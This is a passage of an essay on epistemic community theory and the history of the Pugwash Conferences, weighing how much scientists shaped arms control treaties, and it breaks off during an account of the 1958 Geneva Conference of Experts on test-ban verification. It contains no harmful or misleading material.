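# Epistemic communities and Pugwash as precedents for scientists shaping arms control

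## Expert communities and the making of a treaty

Scientists have proposed limits on weapons since the first years of the nuclear age, and they later proposed limits on pollutants as well. Governments wrote some of these proposals into binding agreements and let many others lapse. Research on how this happens draws mainly on the theory of epistemic communities, a political science account of how networks of experts shape what governments want. It also draws heavily on the record of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, private meetings that have brought together scientists from rival blocs since 1957. Scientists worked on the nuclear test ban, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the Biological Weapons Convention and the treaties that protect the ozone layer, and historians still argue over how much they influenced each.

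*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes scholars who borrow from arms control agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change when designing international institutions for advanced AI. How far this borrowing is justified depends partly on what experts achieved in the earlier cases and how they achieved it.

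A scientist's proposal becomes law between states only when they consent to a text that contains it. A proposal can pass through four stages. Officials discuss it, a government adopts it as its position, negotiators write it into the treaty text (the binding wording that states sign, including annexes and protocols), and states put it into operation. Discussion does not commit a government to anything. Adoption by one government is also not enough, because a treaty between two rivals requires both governments to take up the idea, often for different reasons. Many claims about scientists' influence are true of an early stage but doubtful for a later one.

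### What makes experts an epistemic community

Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who can also claim authority over policy-relevant knowledge in that domain. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, traces the phrase to the sociologist Burkart Holzner in 1968 and to John Ruggie, who brought a broad version of it into international relations in 1975. Ruggie used it to mean a whole way of seeing social reality, while Haas meant a usually small group of people whom a researcher could in principle list by name.

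Four things hold an epistemic community together, and a case from health policy shows them more clearly than most. In the 1970s, hospitals in rich countries began to buy computed tomography scanners, which were very expensive, and specialists from several disciplines began asking how a health service should decide what to pay for. Their answer was health technology assessment, a formal review of what a treatment does and costs. *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* (Löblová, 2018) describes what these specialists had in common.

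They shared values, which Haas calls normative and principled beliefs and which give members a reason to act. They believed that public budgets should cover only treatments that work, or that work well enough for their price. They shared causal beliefs, and so a view of which policy would produce which result. In this case, they believed that decisions based on evidence distribute health care better. They shared standards of evidence, or "notions of validity" in Haas's wording, since all of them accepted that one can measure the value of a treatment and knew what a sound measurement looked like. And they had a common policy aim, to get governments to adopt the method.

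Members of an epistemic community test claims by criteria they set themselves, and outsiders may be unable to apply those criteria. Haas accepts that such a community therefore produces agreed knowledge, which is not necessarily true. His theory concerns political influence, and a community could be influential even if it was wrong. Economists, engineers or lawyers can be members as well as natural scientists, if society values what they know.

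The definition is demanding because other groups that press governments for action have only some of these features. The table follows Haas's comparison.

| Group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | Agreed body of knowledge | Common policy aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lobby or campaign | Yes | No | Disputed or absent | Yes |
| Profession or discipline | No | Yes | Yes | No |
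| Legislature or government agency | No | No | Disputed or absent | No |

Economists as a whole form a profession, since they share methods but disagree about what governments should do. Keynesian economists who work together for a particular set of policies may form an epistemic community. Such a community differs from a lobby or campaign in how it responds to evidence. Haas argues that its members would withdraw from the policy debate if new data undermined their causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would carry on.

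M. J. Peterson's contribution to the special issue *Knowledge, Power, and International Policy Coordination* (Haas 1992) followed whaling industry managers, environmentalists and cetologists (biologists who study whales) as they competed for influence over the international whaling rules. The cetologists determined particular decisions only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Industry had more influence before that, and environmentalists had more afterwards. The cetologists also had a more modest influence that is easy to miss if one looks only at the decisions they determined. Throughout, they had enough standing to keep the most extreme options out of consideration, namely heavier hunting in the 1940s and 1950s and the strictest protection later on.

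It is doubtful that real experts' values and knowledge are related as neatly as Haas describes. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, reports a survey by Mitchell and colleagues of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union, which found that their policy preferences varied with their country and their position on the left-right spectrum. The political scientist Ronald Krebs has asked whether such experts simply reflect their own national culture and strategic interests. This objection matters for arms control because the experts on each side often worked for the governments they advised.

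Scholars also use "epistemic community" far more loosely than Haas defined it. Dunlop found 638 works that cite Haas's essay and concluded that few of them identify a community by its four shared beliefs. Most use the term as a metaphor for any group of experts who give advice. Calling the scientists involved in a treaty an epistemic community therefore requires evidence, and in some cases that evidence is weak.

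### From uncertainty to convergence

In Haas's account, the process begins when leaders cannot tell where their own interest lies. A state's success may depend heavily on what other states choose, and an action may have several consequences that officials can estimate only in part. Leaders faced this uncertainty over how to avert nuclear destruction, and again over a suspected threat to the ozone layer, which is invisible and lies seven to fifteen miles overhead. They need an interpretation of how a physical or social process works, how it connects with others, and what is likely to follow from interfering with it. Raw data or guesses about a rival's intentions would not help them.

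Leaders do not always recognise that they lack the knowledge they need. Haas expects them to follow habit until a crisis or shock disrupts it, although experts can cause the shock themselves by publishing a finding that reaches the newspapers. Officials then turn to specialists, who frame the problem by explaining its causes, pointing out links with other issues, estimating who would gain and lose, and ruling out options that, on their understanding of the problem, would not work. Ruling out options may matter most, because leaders then choose only from those that remain. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that the definition of alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power."

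Advice alone loses influence over time, so members of the expert community next take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies, advisory committees and the secretariats of international organisations, where their view of the problem becomes part of routine work. States can then converge in two ways. Experts in several countries, in touch through conferences and journals, may each persuade their own government. Or experts may persuade one government, which presses the idea on others, as in Emanuel Adler's account of how nuclear arms control spread from an American group to the Soviet Union. Either way, governments come to define their interests in similar terms, which makes agreement possible where it was not before.

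*Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa* (Adler and Haas, 2009), a Spanish translation of the essay that closed the 1992 issue, describes the same process as a kind of evolution, in which an idea appears, spreads, is selected politically and then persists. Adler and Haas compare persistence to a bird's skeleton. Once a species has bones suited to flight, some later paths are closed to it, and an early choice about how to frame a problem limits later negotiators in the same way. They also hypothesise that the more influence a community gains within its own state, the more likely that state is to use its power to promote what the community favours.

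Haas accepts that the distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow expert preferences, which concedes a good deal to rival theories. A community of experts in a weak state might persuade its government completely and change nothing abroad. Haas cites John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, in which experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict.

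Leaders may also consult experts less to learn than to gain support for a policy they have already chosen, or to share the blame if it fails. Dunlop distinguishes communities that formed in the research world from those that officials assembled for a purpose. The committee under Jacques Delors that planned Europe's monetary union belongs to the second group, because political leaders had set the goal and the experts supplied the means. Haas replies that experts consulted for show sometimes move policy in directions leaders did not intend. That is possible, but when a government selected its experts after deciding on a policy, their participation is poor evidence that they changed anything.

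### Three predictions

Löblová reduces the experts' role in the chain to three tasks: spread their views, gain access to decision-makers, and persuade them. In Poland, specialists in health technology assessment ran workshops for officials, some of the specialists gained influence in the health ministry, and the minister adopted the method. A similar community in the Czech Republic pursued the same goal but had not achieved it as of 2018. Effort alone does not explain the difference, so the theory has to include the conditions under which effort succeeds. The most important are technical uncertainty, agreement among experts and access to decision-makers, and each can be stated as a prediction that a historical case could contradict.

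Officials should adopt experts' framing more readily when a subject is new or complex and they hold no settled view than when they already know what they want. A leader who abandoned a firm, long-held position on a familiar question merely because experts advised it would be evidence against this. Cross raises a harder problem, arguing that uncertainty is nearly constant in international politics and that its degree does not necessarily match the degree of expert influence. Officials in a crisis may consult experts without believing them. If she is right, leaders' uncertainty explains very little, since it is present in nearly every case, including the failures. The narrower claim worth testing is that officials adopt experts' framing more readily if they had no position on the particular question before the experts reached them.

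Agreement among experts should also help. Haas observes that when the evidence is ambiguous and specialists split into camps, politics tends to decide the issue. Cross gives the example of cholera. For much of the nineteenth century, scientists disagreed about whether a microbe or foul vapours caused the disease. After they reached a consensus in the late 1890s, governments were able to enact international sanitary guidelines for the first time. In the case of growth hormones in cattle, by contrast, Dunlop reports that European and American experts read the same evidence differently, and each side's government used its own experts to justify a different policy.

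States are predicted to move towards what the experts agree on, but the experts may agree that a treaty is pointless. In negotiations over international commodity agreements, new knowledge indicated that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed.

For Cross, agreement on substance is only part of what makes a community persuasive. She expects groups to have more influence when they have rigorous selection and training, frequent meetings, shared professional norms and a common culture, and she thinks informal meetings in small groups are especially good at producing these qualities. She offers this account as a hypothesis for others to test. It is relevant to Pugwash, whose organisers relied on small, informal meetings.

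The theory of epistemic communities predicts that experts succeed when they can reach every official whose consent the decision requires, and fail when even one is out of reach. Critics complain that the theory takes this access for granted, but Cross answers that many communities are already inside government. Krebs adds that leaders may defer to specialists on technical matters, but rarely on the basic questions of international politics. Arms control involves both, because governments face the technical question of whether an instrument can detect a violation and the political question of whether to stake national security on the answer.

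Experts' influence depends on timing as well as access. In several of the studies that Cross surveys, experts were more persuasive when they shaped the terms of the first debate than when they tried to sway the final decision. In the Haas issue, William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis report this pattern for the talks on international trade in services. Experts convinced governments that such trade was a single subject and worth negotiating about, but once governments understood their interests, bargaining and power mattered more than continuing expert advice. Applied to the stages of uptake, this pattern suggests that scientists have the most influence before a government has fixed its position and less once delegations are negotiating the text, when negotiation analysts and students of domestic politics offer other explanations for the outcome.

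### Treaties, verification and deterrence

Delegations negotiate a treaty's text on instructions from their governments. A government signs to show that it approves the text and intends to join, but for most major treaties signing does not yet bind the state to the terms. The state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, usually after its legislature has agreed. In the United States, this requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. The treaty enters into force when the conditions in its text are met, commonly a minimum number of ratifications.

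Much of what scientists care about is in a treaty's annexes and protocols rather than its main articles. Annexes contain technical detail, such as lists of substances or inspection procedures, and are normally as binding as the articles. A protocol is a further agreement attached to a treaty, sometimes years later, and states must usually ratify it separately. A proposal left out of the original treaty can therefore still become law through a later protocol.

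Verification is how parties to a treaty check that the others are keeping it. A state can observe others without entering their territory by using its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means. On-site inspectors enter another state's territory, where they can see more, including things unrelated to the treaty. States that fear cheating tend to want inspections, but states that fear espionage tend to resist them. A scientific result about what instruments can detect from a distance can shift that argument because it changes how many inspections a treaty needs.

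Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attackers that they would lose more than they could gain. Between nuclear powers, it has mostly rested on the ability to strike back after being hit. This means that a shield against missiles can be dangerous, a conclusion many people find perverse. If one side could destroy most of its rival's missiles and intercept the rest, the rival would have reason to fire first in a crisis. Arms control theorists of the 1950s and 1960s therefore aimed at strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by building more weapons.

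Stability is only one thing that governments want from arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, identifies two others. Advocates of disarmament want to reduce weapons and the institutions that promote them, while seekers of advantage want limits that bind the rival more tightly than themselves. The essay argues that successful agreements have usually served several of these purposes at once. It also notes that some scholars doubt whether anyone can reliably sort weapons into stabilising and destabilising kinds, so the causal belief at the centre of much expert advice was open to dispute.

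A government may sign a text that scientists proposed, and praise their reasoning in public, because its military planners expect the treaty to give it an advantage. This possibility complicates any claim that the scientists influenced its decision.

Official diplomacy is called Track I. Track II refers to unofficial policy talks between people from rival states who do not speak for their governments. Participants can try out an idea without committing anyone to it, which makes frank discussion easier. However, they cannot guarantee that their governments will act on what they discuss. A Track II meeting affects a treaty only if someone carries its ideas back to officials, and that person's access to government may matter more than anything said at the meeting.

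### Tracing influence

Haas calls the research methods straightforward but painstaking. The researcher identifies the members of a community, establishes what they believed, follows their activities, shows how they influenced officials at particular moments, and then asks what else could explain the result. Adler and Haas stress that the contributors to the 1992 issue specified each community's beliefs before looking at its part in policy. This order matters because a researcher who works backwards from the treaty will always find some expert who wanted what it contains.

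Matching wording is the most tangible evidence that scientists influenced a treaty. If an unusual term, a numerical threshold or a list in a particular order appears in a scientists' report and later in the treaty, someone probably copied it. Ordinary phrases are weak evidence because everyone in the field uses them, and two similar texts may both derive from a third. Even if the wording was copied, the government may have settled the policy first and borrowed the language afterwards.

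Letters, minutes and appointment diaries can show that a scientist met an official before the government changed its position, and so could have influenced the change. They can also rule out that influence, for instance when a ministry had already drafted the new position before the meeting. But a meeting that came first doesn't prove influence, because officials hear from many people in the weeks before a decision.

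Testimony from officials can show whether expert advice influenced a decision, because officials know what persuaded them, or at least what they told colleagues had persuaded them. The best testimony is a memorandum written at the time for internal readers, which is much stronger evidence than a speech of thanks at an anniversary. Even documents from the time need some care, because leaders may cite expert advice to justify a choice they made for other reasons.

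The hardest test is counterfactual influence, the difference scientists made compared with what would have happened without them. Haas recommends comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and looking at policy before, during and after its activity. He also suggests identifying the credible alternatives that its influence ruled out. Dunlop regards counterfactual analysis as valuable and underused. In arms control the comparison is often weak, because there were only two superpowers and each treaty was negotiated once. A researcher can still ask whether the government had the same proposal from another source, or whether cost, public protest or military advantage would have led it to the same text. Critics of Haas's own ozone case ask such questions. It is often easier to defend the claim that scientists brought a treaty about sooner or made its limits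 stricter than the claim that no treaty would exist without them.

Dunlop also warns against treating the final agreement as the only measure of experts' influence. Experts mostly affect what officials learn, and an idea may shape policy long after the people who brought it have left. The warning is reasonable, but it makes claims of influence very hard to refute, since any failure can be recast as a delayed success. Such a claim can still be tested if it specifies which officials changed their reasoning and roughly when.

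Participants' memoirs supply much of the detail about private meetings but are weak evidence on their own. Participants write them after the outcome is known, and those whose proposals failed have less reason to write. Löblová remarks that experts often see themselves as "heroes in an epic" who overcome one obstacle after another to bring their wisdom to the king. The problem is worse for the Soviet side of the Cold War cases, where, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes, historians have few documents, so they have to rely more on recollection. Even a scientist who accurately reports that a minister listened and agreed may have no way of knowing that the minister's staff had recommended the same course a month earlier.

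## How Pugwash brought scientists and governments together

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test dropped radioactive fallout on a Japanese fishing boat in the Pacific. The whole crew fell ill and one man died. That December the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned of nuclear war on BBC radio, and he reused the broadcast's closing words in an appeal he released in London on 9 July 1955. Ten scientists signed it with him, including Albert Einstein, who signed shortly before he died. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto, as the appeal became known, called on governments to settle their disputes peacefully and on scientists to "assemble in conference" and assess the danger of the new weapons.

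The appeal crossed political lines from the start. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, stress the role of Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and communist, who worked on the text with Russell, who was firmly anti-communist.

### Eaton's money and the first meeting

The conference took two years to arrange. The organisers planned to meet in New Delhi at the end of 1956, but the Suez crisis forced them to cancel. They were also short of money. They wrote to wealthy people in several countries and received small contributions and refusals, according to the historian Paul Rubinson, quoted in Karnofsky (2019), *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*. Eventually the Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis and the Canadian-American industrialist Cyrus Eaton each offered to pay, and each wanted to choose the place. The organisers accepted Eaton's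 offer and met in July 1957 at his lodge in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia.

*Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (Perry Robinson, 1998) lists twenty-two official participants at the first Pugwash conference: fifteen physicists, two chemists, a biophysicist, a biologist, two physicians and a lawyer. They came from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China, and all but one held academic posts. Eric Burhop, a left-wing Australian physicist, helped to organise the meeting and attended it, but the organisers left him off the list because they wanted the gathering to look closer to the political centre than it was.

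At the end, the participants issued a public statement drafted by the British physicist Cecil Powell. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists behind the American atomic bomb, objected because he wanted a more focused one. The participants also set up a Continuing Committee to arrange further meetings. Russell chaired it, and the other members were Powell, the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch and Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had left the wartime bomb project on grounds of conscience. Rotblat served as Secretary General from 1959 to 1973.

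Eaton paid for the first three conferences in full and helped with two more. He also hosted educators, businessmen and diplomats at Pugwash, and he tended to present the scientists' meetings as part of the same programme. This grew awkward as his politics became better known. He called for friendship with the Soviet Union, attacked the American secretary of state, and in a television interview in May 1958 likened the FBI to the Gestapo. According to Rubinson, as quoted by Karnofsky, anticommunists attacked the conferences by citing Eaton's good relations with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the Lenin Peace Prize he received in 1960. The scientists disliked his publicity-seeking but were reluctant to lose his money.

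In June 1960 the Continuing Committee decided to loosen Pugwash's connection with Eaton. Its Soviet members thought their colleagues were exaggerating the problem. The American members went ahead and told major newspapers in September that Eaton would attend future conferences only as a guest.

Money was scarce for years afterwards. The American branch of Pugwash estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000, about half a million dollars at 2019 prices, and in most years it operated on roughly half of that. The Ford Foundation, which had earlier turned Pugwash down as too political, began giving substantial help in 1965. The shortage of travel money kept scientists from distant countries away until then, and to some extent later.

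### Rules for private talk

Kraft and Sachse find that Pugwash's leaders controlled it closely, despite its reputation for informality. The Continuing Committee decided whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. In principle, participants came as individuals and did not represent governments. They received the papers in advance and spent three to five days discussing them. Except for some plenary sessions, the meetings were closed to outsiders, and participants were not allowed to reveal who had said what. A government adviser could therefore concede a point without the press reporting it.

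The organisers planned the time between sessions as carefully as the sessions themselves. They set aside small rooms for unplanned meetings and scheduled banquets, concerts and walks. Perry Robinson notes that participants sometimes found these encounters more valuable than the formal proceedings. After each conference, the leadership usually published a summary drafted, in his words, "to inform but not unduly to offend."

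National groups did much of the remaining work. Ten existed by 1962 and more than thirty by 1972. They raised money, hosted meetings and sought contacts with their own governments, and each sent the Continuing Committee an annual report and a financial contribution. Some belonged to their country's academy of sciences, which in the Soviet Union was close to the state.

Pugwash's leaders justified this by arguing that scientists share a common language and can put national loyalties aside while they reason together. Kraft and Sachse call both claims myths and think the leaders knew neither was fully true. Delegates took up national and bloc positions at every conference, especially during crises. But the myths were useful because they gave people from rival states a respectable reason to meet and some sense of obligation to one another when relations worsened. They also reassured politicians,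 many of whom already believed that scientists were unusually objective.

### The Stowe dissent

Pugwash at first tried to reach the public as well as governments. At the third conference, held in Austria in September 1958, the participants adopted the Vienna Declaration, a long statement on the arms race, the hazards of bomb tests, the duties of scientists and ending war. Some of them then addressed an audience of about 10,000 in Vienna. Such declarations attracted attention, but they required people with different politics and different relations with their governments to endorse the same text.

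The eighth conference met at Stowe, Vermont, in September 1961, just after the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing. Perry Robinson notes that some participants felt unable to endorse the final statement. The Americans among them included Henry Kissinger, later President Nixon's national security adviser; Donald Brennan, who edited one of the founding books of arms control theory; Robert Bowie; and Amrom Katz. William Penney and Solly Zuckerman did not refuse, although both worked for the British government, so closeness to power does not by itself explain who refused. Perry Robinson suggests that some participants thought public statements came dangerously close to Cold War rhetoric.

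He calls Stowe a possible turning point. The chronology supports this only in part, because the refusals there exposed a disagreement that had already begun to change how Pugwash worked. State Department papers from 1960 and 1961 show American officials complaining that a propagandist faction was gaining ground in Pugwash at the expense of what Walt Rostow, an adviser to President Kennedy, called "serious discussions between technicians." In March 1961, six months before Stowe, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences formed the committee from which a private Soviet-American study group later grew. Working groups also became a routine part of the conferences that year.

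Three years later, at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, Pugwash created two study groups of its own, one on European security and one on biological warfare. A study group could stay with one subject for years and invite people for their knowledge of it. Its members could also do research between meetings, which the conferences had never allowed. Perry Robinson thinks the leadership had come to accept that declarations signed by eminent people no longer had much influence, and that governments would listen to scientists only on subjects the scientists had studied thoroughly. He makes clear that this explanation is partly conjecture, but it fits what the organisation did.

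The change also bears on whether Pugwash was an epistemic community. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Dialogue Across Divides*, observe that people have come to see it as one, but Pugwash as a whole does not meet Haas's definition because its participants disagreed about what they were trying to achieve. In the set of reviews by Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), *Article Review Forum No. 852*, the historian John Krige describes the distress of Japanese members who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, their American and Soviet colleagues started discussions from deterrence, which some of the Japanese saw as a betrayal of the manifesto. Emanuel Adler compared Pugwash to a switchboard that connected groups of experts, which is a better description of the large conferences. A small study group whose members agreed on a problem and a remedy might come much closer to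 Haas's definition.

### Monitored delegates and impatient officials

The Soviet state selected the Soviet delegates itself. It also controlled who could travel from Czechoslovakia and other allied countries, and which subjects were suitable. Vladimir Pavlichenko, an official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, accompanied the Soviet scientists in 1957 as their interpreter. He took part in all of the first fifteen conferences, up to 1965, and in many later meetings. Perry Robinson reports that people throughout Pugwash assumed Pavlichenko was an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, and that he did nothing to discourage the idea. Nobody has confirmed this with documents, but colleagues who believed it presumably chose their words accordingly.

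The Chinese Communist Party went further. Krige summarises research by the historian Gordon Barrett, who found that party officials chose delegates more for political reliability than scientific knowledge, briefed them on what to say and questioned them on their return. Barrett concludes that China used the conferences partly to conceal its nuclear ambitions. China stopped attending after testing its first nuclear bomb in 1964.

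Western governments were less heavy-handed but still interfered. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a hostile study of the conferences. In the same period, the State Department barred advisory board members of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. French officials disapproved of contact with Pugwash for much of the Cold War. Many in the Japanese Pugwash group, meanwhile, thought that scientists compromised themselves morally by working with officials.

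In the early 1960s, the American and British governments began to see the meetings as useful and to send their own scientific advisers and defence specialists. Kraft and Sachse regard the 1960 Moscow conference as especially important in this change. Some American participants kept in close touch with the White House, partly because this made Soviet colleagues take them more seriously. Krige doubts that such people were independent in any strong sense. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, needed no instructions because he could be relied on to present views that Washington was already discussing.

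Scientists whom the state has selected, briefed and watched are a poor guide to what scientists in their country really think. If Pugwash was meant to let independent experts reason together, state control did serious damage, and it contributed to the end of one national group. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, the Czechoslovak group begged the Continuing Committee not to discuss the invasion at a 1969 meeting. The committee refused, and the group's participation ended bitterly.

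The same control could help get an argument to Soviet leaders. Rotblat and Rabinowitch were outsiders in London and Washington and had to rely on better-connected colleagues. Skobeltsyn and the chemist Alexander Topchiev, who also served on the Continuing Committee, belonged to the Soviet elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, adds that Soviet scientists' standing gave them privileged access to their leaders, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups for a hearing. An American who persuaded a well-placed Soviet academician had therefore reached someone who could repeat the argument to Soviet leaders.

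The advantage depended on delegates who listened and were willing to argue at home. A delegate sent only to recite a position could report the other side's views but had no reason to support them. The Chinese case seems closest to this, although Krige objects that Barrett has no evidence that the other participants were deceived. Soviet control limited what delegates could say at the meetings, but it probably did less to limit what they could take back to Moscow. The meetings also had a benefit that had little to do with treaties. Ruth Adams, an administrator of the first conference, told Spencer (1996), in *The impact of Pugwash*, that they had kept alive a sense of international community in countries whose scientists could not move freely.

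### Four functions

Perry Robinson describes four functions that Pugwash took on in turn as it matured. He developed this scheme to describe Pugwash's work on chemical and biological weapons, in which he had taken part for about three decades, but most of it applies to the organisation generally.

The first of Pugwash's four functions was to bring people who were well informed about a weapon into contact with people who worked on policy. Perry Robinson considers this the most valuable of the four. Such contact could also be a matter of luck, since a scientist might meet an official in the corridor of a conference they were attending for different reasons.

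The contacts lasted because the same scientists could meet again the following year and resume a conversation, even when officials changed posts or crises interrupted talks. Governments also seem to have occasionally used the connection as a private channel. In June 1967 three French, three American and two Soviet scientists met Rotblat in Paris and worked out a formula to stop the escalation of the Vietnam War. Two of the French participants knew the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh, and with Kissinger as a link they helped pass messages between Washington and Hanoi. Christiansen and Simonen report that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary at the time, later credited these contacts with preparing the way for the peace negotiations in Paris. The meetings have continued. Pugwash reported on its 63rd conference, in Hiroshima, in November 2025, and on a workshop in Rome about AI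 and nuclear weapons in July 2026.

Policy research was Pugwash's most burdensome function. Study groups examined options that governments had neglected, such as ways for inspectors to visit a laboratory or factory without learning its legitimate secrets, and gave sympathetic officials arguments to use inside their ministries. This work needed staff and data that were hard to obtain, and Pugwash had little money, so it had to rely on friendly research institutes. Its leaders were uneasy about this because they guarded the organisation's independence.

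Pugwash communicated publicly to add political pressure to its private influence. Publicity could also undo that influence, because once it had publicised sound research, critics on either side could portray the research as propaganda. Pugwash's leaders were therefore very cautious and mostly confined themselves to statements that Perry Robinson described as "drafted by committee and often obviously so."

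He concedes that other organisations have performed up to three of these functions, but he considers Pugwash's sustained attempt at all four unique. The functions were sometimes in tension, since the discretion that made contact possible also left the public largely unaware of the research. Even when all four worked, they only got an idea discussed by officials, which is the first stage of uptake.

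### How much credit Pugwash can claim

Leading members of Pugwash wrote much of its history, and Rotblat produced the official accounts. In June 1960 the Continuing Committee decided to use a written history to correct the impression that Eaton had founded the conferences. Rotblat's first official account, published in 1962, traced Pugwash to the scientists' movement that followed the atomic bombing of Japan and presented Eaton as only one of several possible funders. The official histories are useful for establishing who met, where and when, but they are not independent evidence of what the meetings achieved.

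Some later accounts make very large claims for Pugwash. Underwood's biography *Joseph Rotblat* (2009) describes it as instrumental in the 1963 test ban treaty and credits it with helping to bring about the Biological Weapons Convention and the ABM Treaty, then assigns the credit to Rotblat himself. Supporting that last claim would require showing what Rotblat did that officials in Washington and Moscow would not have done without him. Christiansen and Simonen more cautiously write that Pugwash helped lay the groundwork for seven agreements. However, "groundwork" could mean anything from drafting a clause to hosting a dinner, and their opening page refers to the organisation's "modest impact on world politics."

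Evangelista found a draft memorandum of September 1972 in the archive of the Academy of Sciences in Moscow, written by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet Pugwash group. He told the Academy's leadership that governments had examined several Pugwash proposals and used them in working out international agreements. He listed the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Seabed Treaty (which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor), the Biological Weapons Convention, the ABM Treaty and the first strategic arms limitation agreement, SALT I.

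Millionshchikov wrote for internal readers in the year several of these agreements were signed, and he evidently thought his superiors would find the claim believable. But as Evangelista and colleagues note, he was seeking to justify continued government support, so he had a strong reason to list as many treaties as he plausibly could. The passages Evangelista quotes do not connect any particular proposal with any particular article of a treaty. They are good evidence that Soviet officials discussed ideas from Pugwash, but much weaker evidence that those ideas determined the text of the treaties.

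In 1995 the Norwegian Nobel Committee divided the Peace Prize between Rotblat and Pugwash "for their efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics." The committee was rewarding almost four decades of work and did not credit them with any treaty in its citation. The prize is evidence that they were respected, and it also drew scholars to a subject that few had studied.

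Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) examined those scholars' findings and identified three obstacles to judging the organisation's influence: its meetings were private, its structure was complicated and it had no institutional archive. Karnofsky, whose organisation funded the review, nevertheless thought it made a fairly strong case that Pugwash had influenced international politics, especially on the test ban and the ABM Treaty. He was impressed that people closely involved in the negotiations credited Pugwash directly. However, negotiators may give old colleagues too much credit, and Karnofsky cautions that a literature review is no substitute for a detailed case study. Lodovica Clavarino, one of the reviewers in the 2019 forum, calls influence on nuclear policy probably the hardest question about Pugwash and thinks the historians under review were perhaps wise not to tackle it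 fully.

Pugwash's influence is hard to trace partly because its rule against attribution, which let participants speak frankly, also prevented them from recording who had persuaded whom. When Perry Robinson wrote in 1998, Pugwash still had no procedure for releasing people from that obligation. He called his conclusions tentative and said only that it was reasonable to think Pugwash and the stronger controls on chemical and biological weapons were connected. The general record supports little more than that. Historians can establish more about specific proposals that they can date and follow through government papers. One example is the sealed seismic stations that scientists suggested for monitoring a nuclear test ban.

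## The test ban: scientists and the question of whether a ban could be checked

In March 1954, the American test Bravo contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. It had a yield of 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT. About half of the radioactivity fell nearby, and the rest rose into the stratosphere and came down around the world over several years. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, von Hippel (2025) traces the global movement against testing to this fallout. The public worried most about strontium-90, especially after a survey of baby teeth in St Louis. The chemist Linus Pauling and the Soviet bomb designer Andrei Sakharov were more concerned about carbon-14, which stays radioactive for thousands of years and which they estimated would cause millions of cancers and genetic defects. Edward Teller, the leading American advocate of further testing, answered that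 cigarettes would shorten lives far more than fallout.

By the mid-1950s both superpowers were willing to discuss a ban, but they disagreed about what should come first. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that the Soviet Union wanted to outlaw tests first and set up controls later, because it thought inspections without a treaty would only help American spies. The United States wanted controls first, because a closed society could test in secret. In 1957 Soviet negotiators made large concessions, accepting the idea of control posts on their territory and a British suggestion that technical working groups study how to monitor a ban.

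That September the United States fired Rainier, an explosion of 1.7 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) under the Nevada desert, and for the first time kept all the radioactive products underground. This was useful to the weapons laboratories, which had sometimes waited three weeks for a wind that would carry fallout away from nearby towns. But it also deprived other countries of the debris they used to recognise a test. They could detect a contained explosion only from the shaking of the ground, which could be mistaken for an earthquake.

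### The 1958 Conference of Experts

Early in 1958 President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, asked a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe whether the United States could monitor a test ban. The panel reported in April that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. It had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier. The panel also advised that a ban would carry little risk and bring large political advantages, although it included no diplomats or political scientists. Teller complained that the panel had ignored deliberate evasion.

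On 31 March the Soviet Union had announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. This put pressure on Washington, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Eisenhower responded by proposing a meeting of technical experts. Khrushchev refused at first, arguing that a test ban was a political matter, but agreed in May. Soviet officials assumed that a treaty would follow and expected the experts to work out its details, while the Americans expected them to find out whether a treaty was feasible at all.

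The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to late August 1958. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* lists participants from the United States, Britain, France, Canada, the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania. They were to study how to detect violations of a possible agreement to suspend tests, and they had no authority to negotiate one. The American delegates were scientists, with three fairly junior diplomats observing. The Soviet delegation included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior Foreign Ministry official who spent the next five years negotiating on the subject.

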